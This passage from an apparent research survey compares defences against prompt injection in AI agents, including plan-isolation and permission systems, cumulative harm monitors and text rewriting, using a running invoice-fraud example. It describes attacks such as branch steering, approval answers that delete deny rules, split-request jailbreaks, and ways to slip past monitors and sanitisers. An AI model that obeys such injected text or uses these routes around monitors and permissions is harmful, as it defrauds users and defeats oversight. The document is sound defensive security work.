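For the third step, the interpreter attaches a record to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the record as a list of the value's sources and permitted readers. A policy might forbid the agent to email private data to anyone who isn't a permitted reader.

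CaMeL separates planning from reading, which gives it a property called control-flow integrity. Hostile text can change a value or affect which of the planned branches runs, but it can't introduce a new action. CaMeL keeps this property throughout, while a guardrail that repairs plans tries to restore it after the agent has read the attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on groups of agents in which a coordinator delegates work to specialists. They ran 949 attacked cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. All of the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. The coordinator copied text from a tool result into its instructions to a specialist, whose planner treated the text as a trusted request. A version that passes values from tool results through a separate channel stopped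 every attack in the test.

A guardrail that repairs plans by sending the agent feedback could have the same weakness. If the feedback quotes or summarises the attacker's text, the agent may read that text again and trust it more because it comes from the guardrail.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies on data, so these results cover only control flow and don't show how well CaMeL would protect the account number.

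On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack in the security test without any added defense, so it would gain no measurable security benefit in that test. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and the adaptive attacks of Chen and colleagues often succeeded against an agent running the same model.

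A larger problem comes up when the agent can't know the steps until it has read something. "Do what Alice's email asks" is a reasonable request, but a planner that never reads the email can't write a program for it. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks, includes helpful instructions in the material the agent reads. Nearly all the defences it tested struggled, although they had done almost perfectly on older benchmarks. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model, and no attack succeeded either. An agent that refused everything would get the same score. *AutoDojo* did not run its own tests of CaMeL on this benchmark because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks.

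A planner can allow for the unknown by writing more branches, but this gives an attacker more branches to choose from. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models.

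Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering. An advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the model that reads the screen identifies it as one, and the agent clicks on the advertisement because its plan includes a routine for closing such notices. The planner has approved every action the agent takes. The attacker therefore settles for the most useful action the plan already permits, much as an attacker facing a guardrail that repairs aims for whatever the repair will leave in place.

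### Rules for each tool call

A less drastic approach is to let the agent read everything and restrict only its tool calls. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) does this with a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow messages only to Alice. Ordinary code applies the rules, so hostile text can't override them, and by default the code blocks any call that matches no rule.

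When Progent blocks an action, the operator can have it end the run, ask the user, or send the agent a message with the reason and an instruction to try another way of finishing the task. Shi and colleagues use the message by default, so Progent also gives the agent a chance to repair its plan, though the new plan has to pass the same rules.

Somebody has to write those rules for every task, and Progent gives the job to a language model. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before any hostile text has arrived, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A solver, which is a program for settling logical questions, checks whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies:

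A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the agent's policy takes effect automatically if it lets the agent do no more than before. Any other change expands the agent's permissions and needs approval. An injection that fools the policy-writing model therefore can't widen those permissions unless the approver agrees.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as the agent. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. Task completion stayed about the same, a much better result than CaMeL's. GPT-4o is an old model, but Progent also helped agents that were harder to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

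Most of the protection in these tests came from a well-drafted first policy. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check couldn't stop anything. The first policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to read.

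Agent Security Bench is also a favourable test for this kind of defence, because its attacks depend on attack-specific tools, which a rule can withhold from the agent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines permissions with a more explicit middle verdict, which is to ask the user. It drafts rules from the user's request and has the user confirm them before the agent calls its first tool. It then allows or denies each call, or asks the user when the rules don't settle the matter. It also repairs a call's arguments by replacing passwords and similar secrets with placeholders. On three benchmarks where unprotected models already resisted at least 92.78% of attacks, ClawGuard stopped every attack. Against hostile instructions in skill files, it raised the share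 of attacks stopped from 56.67% to 86.67%.

### What remains of the invoice attack

In the invoice case, both designs would remove most of what the attacker asked for. The comparison below assumes that the planner or the policy-writing model handles the employee's request sensibly and the company has no special rules about payees.

| Attacker's gain | With CaMeL | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding rule | Impossible, as the plan has no such step | Blocked unless someone approves an expansion |
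| Payment history sent out | Impossible | Blocked unless someone approves an expansion |
| Payment history looked up | Impossible | Possible if a general rule allows such lookups |
| New account saved as the default | Impossible | Blocked unless someone approves an expansion |
| 1,200 euros paid into the attacker's account | Possible | Possible |
| Higher amount, if the employee didn't state one | Possible up to the limit | Possible up to the limit |
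| False statement in the agent's report | Possible | Possible |
| Injected text in the agent's history | The planner never reads it | Still there |

The agent's job is to pay the invoice, so it needs permission to make payments. The employee named an amount but not an account, and both systems may take the account from the email.

Progent could even make the redirected payment harder to undo. Suppose its first policy allows a payment of 1,200 euros to any account. After the agent reads the email, the policy-writing model may restrict payments to the account given in the email, just as it restricts messages to Alice once the agent learns her address. The solver correctly finds that the new policy allows less than the old one and applies it without asking anyone. The agent could then pay only the attacker, and would need approval to pay the supplier's real account.

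The company could prevent this with a fixed rule that every payee account must come from its own records. CaMeL can enforce the rule by checking where a value came from, and Progent by checking the account against a list of trusted ones. The rule would also block genuine changes of account until a person confirmed them, a minor inconvenience for a company whose suppliers seldom change banks. But someone has to think of the rule in advance, along with similar rules for amounts, delivery addresses and everything else an attacker might alter.

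False statements are harder to deal with. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks on an agent's text, or attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as steering a shopping agent towards one of several acceptable products. With CaMeL, the model without tools may write the summary from the attacker's email. If the summary repeats the false claim that the supplier has changed banks, the employee may update the records himself, and limits on the agent don't apply to his actions.

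Adding permission limits to a repairing guardrail helps least against altered values and false statements, which are also what the guardrail is most likely to miss. An auditor such as PAA is more likely to catch them.

### Who decides what a redaction leaves in

Repair by redaction also raises the problem of how to release some data safely, which computer scientists studied long before agents existed. Few useful systems can keep all their data secret. A company, for example, has to tell a supplier which of the supplier's invoices it has paid. Security researchers call such a deliberate release declassification. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) proposed a condition for doing this safely, which is that an attacker must have no influence over what the system releases or whether it releases anything.

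A simplified version of the condition compares what an outsider sees in two situations. Let O(d, x) be the output that reaches him when the company's private data are d and the incoming email is x, and let x₀ be an ordinary email. Then for every attack x and every pair of possible data sets d₁ and d₂:

if O(d₁, x₀) = O(d₂, x₀), then O(d₁, x) = O(d₂, x)

In words, if an ordinary email wouldn't let him tell two data sets apart, a hostile one mustn't either.

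A guardrail can redact everything on its list and still break this condition. Suppose the usual reply to an invoice is a short confirmation of payment that doesn't depend on what else the company has bought. The attacker's email leads the agent to attach the payment history, and a guardrail removes the bank details. The remaining names, dates and amounts differ from company to company, so the attacker learns something he wouldn't have learned from the usual reply. Similarly, in tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, the models withheld a password but sent the bank balance and home address.

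The attacker may also influence the redaction itself. Suppose the employee does ask the agent to send the supplier a statement of its payments. A model reads the correspondence and removes the records it judges unrelated to this supplier. If the attacker claims in an email that two other firms belong to the same group, the model may leave their payments in the statement the employee authorised.

To satisfy the condition, the system has to determine the message's contents from information the attacker can't change. It could select payments by the supplier's number in the company's own records before any model reads the email. It has to determine the recipient the same way. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of a CaMeL-style policy that requires a message's subject and body to be free of untrusted data but accepts an address taken from an untrusted email. A payment history drawn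 from company records would pass that check, so the policy alone wouldn't stop the system from sending it to an address the attacker supplied. CaMeL would need a second policy that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the data.

### When an answer changes the rules

Permissions limit harm only while they stay in place. This matters even for asking the user, which looks like the mildest of the middle verdicts because the agent waits and a person decides. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated how permissions can change with an imaginary user, O'Hara. They wrote that to find out whether O'Hara could read a file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the access rules, and whether he can change who may change them.

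Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, found that some coding agents fail the second of these checks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write rules that deny the agent certain files or commands. Other tool calls may trigger a permission prompt, which a plugin, a remote approval service or a phone app can answer in the user's place. Anthropic promises in its documentation that no such answer can override a deny rule.

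The promise holds for each decision but not for a whole run, because an answer can also contain changes to the rules. In the attack, a remote service approves a harmless command and attaches a change that deletes the rule protecting the project's secrets. Claude Code saves the change, and the agent can then read the secrets in that session and later ones. The strict sandbox, which is supposed to confine the agent's commands, doesn't help because it takes its limits from the same rules.

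The deletion worked in all six runs on each route that Fei and colleagues tried, and in all 24 runs with live models. When the service sent the same approval without the deletion, the secrets stayed protected every time. Rules that an administrator had set at a higher level also held. Five of 70 tools that relay permission prompts to another device or service would pass on such a deletion, including Anthropic's own Remote Control. The saved settings don't record who made a change, so the deletion looks like the owner's edit.

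An attacker who can only send an email couldn't do this, because the attack requires control of whatever answers the prompt. Fei and colleagues also found a less exotic problem, in which an honest answer has the same effect. Some agents let the user reply "always" and then save a broader permission than the question implied:

- In opencode, "always" in reply to a request to delete one file saved a permission for the whole delete command, which overrode the user's ban on a more destructive form of it.
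- In Gemini CLI, approving one harmless operation of a version-control program could permit all its operations, including one that the user had denied.
- In Codex, the user's ban held, but a saved approval let later commands run outside the sandbox and send a project file to another machine.

An injection could exploit this by leading the agent to ask a harmless-looking question first. Fei and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which text in a code repository led an agent to propose an overly broad permission, which a person approved and the software saved. In the invoice case, the employee might approve the new account with "always", and a badly designed system might save this as permission to pay any account. The agent would then pay the next false invoice without asking the employee.

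Fei and colleagues prove that if an agent's software doesn't record who wrote each rule, it can safely accept only changes that keep every current denial in place. Progent's automatic updates meet this standard because the solver accepts only policies that allow no more than before. When saving an answer, the software should either limit the permission to the exact call in question or rank it no higher than any existing ban. A sandbox that reads the same rules needs a separate check, as the Codex case shows.

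The fix for Claude Code is a filter placed where all answers arrive. It rejects changes that would weaken a deny rule or loosen the sandbox, and it kept the restrictions in place in every attack run. It should also cause little disruption, since only two of the 2,227 marketplace plugins that Fei and colleagues examined send rule changes.

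## The case for adding up harm across steps and sessions

A limit on each payment doesn't stop an attacker who gets the agent to make many payments. Guardrails that repair or block have the same weakness if they check each step separately, because every step can pass no matter how large the total harm grows. The remedy is to keep a running total of the harm, or of signs of it, and act when the total gets too large.

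### Salami fraud and structuring

Salami fraud is a series of thefts, each too small for the victim to notice. In Edmonton, Canada, a man who serviced the transit agency's fare boxes used a magnet to lift out coins one at a time. Over 13 years he took 37 tonnes of coins, worth nearly C$2.4 million, or about C$500 a day. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 1996.

In 1998, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men with fraud, alleging that they had fitted petrol pumps with computer chips that slightly overstated the amount pumped. Some customers noticed that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold. They could compare the total with the size of the tank, which the pump's owner could not alter.

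Structuring applies the same idea to a reporting rule. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer with something to hide may split a large deposit into several smaller ones. In 1986 the US Congress made the splitting itself a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Banks must also report suspected splitting, even if every deposit is below the limit. Canada's reporting rule adds together transactions made within 24 hours.

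Some of these reports named innocent people. The authorities could seize money based on a single report, and an innocent owner might have to spend $20,000 or more on legal proceedings to recover it. After press reports of arbitrary seizures in 2014, the US tax authority narrowed its practice. A guardrail that adds up an agent's steps has a similar problem, because a series of small, legitimate steps can look like an attack.

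### The salami theorem

In *The Salami Slicing Threat*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a theorem about language models. They studied jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful content out of a chatbot, but the argument applies to any filter that judges only what the latest step adds.

Let H(c) be the harm in a conversation c so far, and let Δ(p, c) be the harm that the next prompt p would add, together with the model's answer to it. The model refuses p only when Δ(p, c) is greater than a threshold T. Now suppose the attacker has an opening prompt after which, however the conversation goes, there is always a next prompt p with

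τ < Δ(p, c) < T

for some fixed τ greater than zero. Then for any level h, the attacker can push the total harm above h without a single refusal. Each step adds more than τ, so n steps add more than n·τ, and any n above h/τ is enough.

With h = 10 and τ = 0.2, h/τ is 50. The proof uses 51 steps, but 50 would be enough because each step adds slightly more than 0.2.

The proof is only repeated addition, so it depends on the premise that another useful step is always available. That premise can fail in two ways. The harm may run out, since a thief can't take more than the account holds. Or the steps may shrink. If the first adds 0.2, the second 0.1, the third 0.05 and so on, every step adds something but the total never reaches 0.4. A weaker premise, that useful steps exist until the total reaches some particular h, is much more plausible. It shows only that the total can reach h, but that can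 be enough for an attacker who wants a fixed amount, such as 5,000 euros.

The theorem also assumes that the filter ignores the running total. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues examined one internal component of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small and old model. Earlier work had linked this component to safety, and in 96% of the attacks they examined, it gave the most weight to the latest step. The result is suggestive, but it is only weak evidence about what makes a current model refuse.

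The team tested the attacks on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old. A fixed sequence of ten prompts succeeded in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. A version that adapted to the model's answers succeeded in 90% to 99%. Policy constraints kept the team from testing OpenAI's o1 and o3 or any Claude model.

Their defence, Cumulative Query Auditing, combines all of the user's prompts into one text after each new prompt and uses a judging model to check whether that text is harmful. They tested it on GPT-4o against both versions of their own attack and two older attacks that also use several turns.

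| Attack | Success without audit | Success with audit | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salami, fixed prompts | 87% | 48% | 44.8% |
| Salami, adaptive | 91% | 65% | 28.6% |
| Crescendo | 64% | 38% | 40.6% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 54% | 19% | 64.8% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as blocking at least 44.8% of salami attacks, but that is true only of the fixed version. The audit refused none of 52 harmless requests, which is encouraging, but with so few tests the true false-alarm rate could be about 6%.

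In its present form, this kind of audit wouldn't help much against indirect injection, because it covers only what the user typed. In the invoice case, the employee typed nothing wrong. A version for agents would have to add up what the agent does.

### Ten chances to survive a repair

Repair gives an attacker a cheap way to try again. The task continues, nobody may notice anything, and he can send another email tomorrow. If each attempt survives the repair with chance s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts survives is:

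1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.1 and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65%. On average, one of the ten attempts succeeds, so if each success costs the company 1,200 euros, the expected loss is 1,200 euros.

Retries help even more when an attack needs several parts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give the formula. If part i passes with chance rᵢ and the attacker can try each part R times, the whole attack succeeds with probability:

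∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᴿ]

Suppose an attack needs all three of its parts to pass, and each part has a 10% chance of passing per attempt. The attack succeeds 0.1% of the time if the attacker tries each part once, but 28% of the time if the attacker can try each part ten times.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so assuming independence can overstate or understate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a guardrail always fails on one kind of email in ten and always handles the rest correctly. An attacker who sends ten copies of the same email still has only a 10% chance, because the guardrail treats every copy the same way. He needs ten different emails to reach 65%.

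An attacker who changes his approach after a failure can do much better than the formula predicts. In one control test by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, attackers succeeded 8.75% of the time against a simple text classifier when they had one attempt at each part of a task. With one retry per part, in which they could change the wording and the account, they succeeded 98.75% of the time. The tasks had about four parts each, so independent attempts would have raised the rate to only about 39%.

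An alert changes the result in the defender's favour. Suppose that each failed attempt leads, with probability w, to someone noticing and ending the attacker's campaign. The chance that he succeeds within n attempts is then:

s · (1 − xⁿ) / (1 − x), where x = (1 − s)(1 − w)

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign (w) | Success within ten attempts (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 34% |
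| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even if only one failure in five leads to action, the attacker's chance falls by almost half, without the repairs getting any better. TRIAD loses this advantage by repairing silently, and it can't detect that yesterday's run contained a similar email. In the invoice case, one phone call to the supplier would probably stop all further attempts from that mailbox.

A budget works without human monitoring. If the guardrail repairs at most three emails from one sender and then blocks that sender, the attacker's chance of success falls from 65% to 27%. But an attacker with many addresses gets a new budget with each one. An attacker who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox can also use up the budget on purpose, so that the guardrail blocks the supplier's genuine invoices. A budget on the harm, such as a monthly spending limit, avoids the problem of multiple addresses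 because it applies no matter who sent the emails.

### Harm split across requests

In a split-request attack, no step is even slightly harmful on its own. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that an attacker could have a weak language model divide up a harmful task, send the innocent-looking parts to a stronger and safer model, and combine the answers. The same year, Glukhov and colleagues formalized how someone can infer forbidden information from answers that are each permissible.

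Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up questions. They assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safe models refused and weak models got wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and answered 1.3% correctly. The weak model alone did little better than guessing. An attacker who split the questions up got 45% to 51% right.

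An agent can also split the task itself. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, gave a planning model single requests like those an employee might make. One was for live customer figures that board members could open on their own devices. The planner produced three steps: extract the records, reformat them, and publish them to an outside service. Each step passed six kinds of safety classifier, but the steps together released personal data without the approval that company policy required. This happened in 10 of 14 scenarios.

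Ahad and colleagues then combined fixed rules about where data could go with a language model that checked each plan as a whole. Together they caught all ten violations and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. Catching all ten is less impressive than it looks, because a scenario counted as a violation only if that same model had flagged the plan. Eight plans are also too few to show that false alarms are rare.

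Still, the example shows that after a repairing guardrail removes one step, it should check that the remaining steps are safe together as well as separately. In the invoice case, looking up the payment history and replying to the supplier are both ordinary steps, but together they can send the history to the attacker.

### Monitors that read the whole sequence

A monitor has to combine many small signals into one decision. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that the average risk per turn is not enough for this. If one turn has a risk of 0.9 and nine others have a risk of zero, the average is only 0.09, so an attacker can hide a harmful turn by adding harmless ones.

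Another method gives older steps less weight. *THRD* (2026), a defence for chatbots, combines the latest turn with the history, and *Cognitive Firewall* describes its score as decaying over time. Decay keeps an old false alarm from counting against a user for ever, but a patient attacker can exploit it. Suppose a monitor multiplies its score by 0.9 before each step and then adds the new step's risk. If every step has a risk of 0.2, the risks add up to 10 after 50 steps, but the score never reaches 2, so a monitor with a threshold of 2 would never raise an alarm.

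*THRD* also judges each answer only after the user has received it, and the result counts towards the next turn. This delay is tolerable in a conversation where no single answer does much damage, but too late to stop a payment. TurnGate, which *SpecGuard* (2026) briefly describes, instead tries to find the earliest turn at which the harm becomes possible.

Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps a record of each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and asks a model to judge them together. A monitor that looks only at recent requests is easy to defeat, because an attacker can send harmless ones until the suspicious ones drop out of view. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). Keeping the record raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with one model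 and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. Attackers who mixed in many harmless requests could still raise the false alarm rate considerably.

The most useful comparison is a more recent paper, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), which tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some transcripts contained a harmful task that the user had split into parts, and others contained an injection in a tool's result. For monitors that use the open-weight model Gemma 4, the table shows the share of harmful runs each caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. "In time" means that the first alarm came after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the attacker's goal.

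| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks, caught | Split tasks, in time | Injections, caught | Injections, in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole sequence, for its overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable setting | – |
| The whole sequence, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Passages picked from the whole sequence | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

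Reading the whole sequence helps only if the monitor judges the right thing. The monitor that looked for overall intent had an AUC of 0.52 on injections, about the same as chance. The harmless runs in that test also contained injections, which the agent had read and ignored. The monitor flagged at least 63% of these runs at every setting where it raised any alarms. GPT-4o made the same mistake in the *ToolSafe* test.

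Most of the alarms that missed the window on split tasks came too early. Stopping a run early still prevents the harm, but many of these alarms concerned preparatory steps that caused no harm directly, and honest users take preparatory steps too. In one of the 21 cases that Pramod and colleagues inspected, nothing harmful had appeared before the alarm. With most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of runs in which the agent refused a harmful request straight away.

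A 10% limit on false alarms is generous. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor at that limit flags about 100 harmless runs for every harmful one. This might be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a second, more careful check, but not if it ends the run.

Reading everything also takes more compute as a run gets longer. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every message of a 72-message run reads 2,628 messages instead of 72. Pramod and colleagues note that the difference is usually smaller in practice, since a monitor can skip messages where the agent doesn't act. Their transcripts are also limited, because one model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and the main results don't include attackers who adapt to the monitor.

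### When nobody can link the attempts

In 2008, authorities arrested a man for fraudulently opening 58,000 accounts to collect the few cents that online brokers deposit to verify a new account. A running total for each account would have shown nothing unusual. Harmful requests split into smaller ones are hard to detect for the same reason, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, concludes that a monitor can recognise some of them only by linking separate sessions.

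Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied an attacker who sends each part of a harmful programming task from a different identity, which the AI service can't connect to the others, and combines the answers elsewhere. They collected 91 such tasks, split into 365 parts, and 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

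In the main test, where attackers had one attempt at each part, the best practical monitor that kept within these limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. Better understanding of the requests wouldn't help much, because an honest programmer and an attacker may ask for exactly the same thing. For an ideal defender in this position, the lowest possible success rate is:

max(0, 1 − B/D)

Here B is the number of honest requests the defender is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Suppose there is one honest request for each of the 365 parts. Blocking one part stops a task, so stopping all 91 tasks means blocking 91 honest requests, or 25% of them. A defender willing to block only 1% of honest requests would stop about 4% of the tasks.

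A company protecting its own agent is in a better position than an AI service with millions of users it doesn't know. The company can total the harm to each thing it wants to protect, without knowing who the attacker is. For example, it could count how much money the agent has sent to new accounts this month, or how many customer records have left the company. This works best for actions that honest work rarely requires, such as payments to new accounts, and poorly for routine ones, such as reading files. It also misses an attacker who takes one small payment from each of a thousand companies.

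### When partial success is worth nothing

The case for adding up harm assumes that small successes are worth something to the attacker, and there is good evidence that they often aren't. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues argued that researchers had been counting attacks as successful merely because the model didn't refuse, even though many of the answers were useless. Their scoring method therefore also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and it gives zero to an answer that complies but is as vague and unconvincing as possible.

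Nikolić and colleagues measured the loss more directly in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Because weapon instructions are hard to check for correctness, they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. The jailbreaks worked, but they reduced the accuracy of the answers by as much as 92%.

In *WASP* (2025), the best-known evidence on agents, Evtimov and colleagues planted injections in web pages that agents visited. The agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in up to 86% of cases but finished the attacker's task in at most 17%. The paper calls this "security by incompetence". On DeepSeek Harness, one judge also counted more partial than full compliance, with no sign that the attacker gained from the partial cases.

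Splitting a task has a similar drawback. Sun, Zhao and colleagues started with 491 split tasks, and only 262 produced a working program. In the others, the parts or the assembled program failed their tests. Brown and colleagues found that splitting a harmless question gave worse answers than asking it directly, so an attacker splits a task only because he has to.

A running total of harm is most useful when an attacker can collect what he wants in pieces. Suppose an attack has ten parts, and each independently has a 0.5 chance of surviving repair. If the parts are ten batches of customer records, the attacker expects to get half of them. If they are ten pieces of a program that needs all ten to run, he has about one chance in a thousand of getting a working program. StrongREJECT and the jailbreak tax concern answers that are much like the program, since an attacker gains little from instructions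 with a serious mistake in them. An agent in an office handles money, records and permissions, which an attacker can mostly collect in pieces.

A half-finished attack on an agent can also be more useful to an attacker than a half-correct answer from a chatbot, because it may leave a lasting change, such as the attacker's account saved as the default for paying a supplier.

### Whether better agents have closed the gap

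The agents in *WASP* ran on models that are now well over a year old. An agent's incompetence is a poor defence against attacks, because developers are trying to make agents more competent. Pramod and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can finish unaided has doubled about every seven months. An agent that can finish longer tasks for its user can presumably finish longer ones for an attacker.

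Several results support this. Liu and colleagues' attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 show that current agents can finish an attacker's task, though not how often they do. When Ahad and colleagues replaced their planner with a weaker one, the share of scenarios ending in a policy violation fell from 71% to 36%, though they tested only 14 scenarios. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) found that newer image generators completed more of the hateful stories that users had split across several prompts. Image generators aren't agents, but the reason is probably similar, since a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better.

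Better models are also harder to fool, which has the opposite effect. Suppose an older agent begins to follow 60% of injections and finishes a fifth of those it begins, while a newer agent begins 20% and finishes four-fifths. The attacker fully succeeds in 12% of cases against the older agent and 16% against the newer one, so the newer agent is slightly more dangerous despite being much harder to fool. Partial compliance falls from 48% to 4%. These numbers are invented, and rerunning *WASP* on current agents would be a better guide, but they show that an agent can begin to follow fewer injections without becoming safer.

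Repair can bring partial compliance back even when the agent is capable. In *WASP*, the attacker usually got only part of what he wanted because the agent was clumsy, and a clumsy agent may also do that part badly. When a guardrail removes one step from a capable agent's plan, the agent can still do the other steps well, including any that serve the attacker.

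## What survives a repair

People who favour repair and people who favour blocking disagree mostly about s, the chance that an attack still does harm after a guardrail has repaired it. Repair saves legitimate work with almost no added risk if s is near zero, but attackers can plan for the repair if s is high. Nobody has a good estimate of s, partly because it isn't obvious what a correct repair would be.

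### What counts as a correct repair

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked this about ordinary programs in *Edit Automata*. They studied monitors that check each action an untrusted program tries to take. Earlier monitors could only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. In the invoice case, a guardrail that drops the forwarding rule suppresses an action, and a guardrail that makes the agent look up the supplier's account on file inserts an action.

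Ligatti and colleagues set two conditions for a good monitor. Let σ be the sequence of actions the program attempts, E(σ) the sequence the monitor lets through, and P the policy:

- Soundness: E(σ) obeys P for every σ.
- Transparency: if σ already obeys P, then E(σ) ≅ σ.

The symbol ≅ means that two sequences have the same effect, such as closing a file once and closing it twice. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but useless. Transparency rules it out by requiring the monitor to preserve the effect of runs that obey the policy. But when σ breaks the policy, transparency doesn't apply, and soundness requires only that the output obey the policy.

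In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) showed how much freedom this leaves by comparing two edit automata for the same policy, both from the work of Ligatti and colleagues. The policy requires a market customer who takes some apples to pay for the same number. Ligatti and colleagues drew one automaton by hand as an example, and Bielova and Massacci built the other by following a general proof.

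| What the customer tries to do | Hand-drawn automaton lets through | Automaton from the proof lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 1, take 1 | Take 1, pay for 1 | Pay for 1, take 1 |
| Take 1, browse, pay for 2, take 2 | Warning, take 2, pay for 2 | Nothing |
| Pay for 1, browse, pay for 2, take 2, browse | Browse, warning | Nothing |

The two automata give the same result on the valid purchase, since the order of taking and paying doesn't matter. On the bad runs, one salvages something and the other drops everything. *Iterative enforcement by suppression* (Bielova and Massacci, 2012) states the general form of the objection, which is that soundness and transparency can't distinguish a monitor that makes a small change from one that discards the whole run. The paper's remedy is to treat a run as a series of repeated transactions and remove only the bad ones. This suits a market with one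 purchase after another, but not the invoice case, where the legitimate payment and the fraud are the same transaction.

Soundness also depends entirely on the policy. If the policy bans only rules that forward mail to outside addresses, a run that pays the attacker and mails him the payment history still counts as a sound repair.

A better standard for agents compares the run on the supplier's email as it arrived with a run on the same email without the attacker's additions. A repair is complete if the first run gives the attacker nothing that the second wouldn't have given him. The runs may differ in ways that don't help him, so the agent can still warn the employee. Robust declassification is based on a similar comparison for released data.

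No guardrail can check this directly, because it never has x₀. Ligatti and colleagues explain that a monitor observes one run at a time, so it can enforce only policies that it can check from a single run. This excludes rules about information flow, which compare several possible runs. But a tester who wrote the attack has x₀ and can run both versions.

### Rewriting the incoming text

SIC, short for Soft Instruction Control, repairs text before the agent reads it. Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, designed it to neutralise every instruction in a tool's result, so that the user's request is the only instruction left. It works as follows:

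1. The software adds a harmless test instruction, an order to clean the windows, to the text.
2. A language model rewrites the text and masks, rephrases or deletes anything that reads as an instruction. The software can repeat these two steps.
3. If the test instruction is still there, something has interfered with the rewriting, and the agent halts.
4. A model checks the rewritten text for remaining instructions, first as a whole and then, optionally, in pieces. If it finds any, the agent halts.
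5. Otherwise the software removes the placeholders and passes the text to the agent.

The test instruction guards against an attacker who tells the rewriting model to leave his text unchanged, because a model that obeys will probably leave the test instruction unchanged too.

Walter and colleagues tested SIC on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks with four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Two standard attacks never succeeded. The researchers then tried a much stronger attacker, who knew the whole system and used a language model to evolve a separate text for each case. This attacker succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 75% with no defence and 49% against the next best defence.

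The texts that got through often contained no imperative sentences. Some described a task or a performance test and included a ready-made, structured tool call, which the agent executed. Others imitated an official policy notice or reported a technical fault that made the attacker's next step look necessary. Walter and colleagues suggest banning structured tool calls in outside text, which might stop the attacks that include them but wouldn't help with an invented fault.

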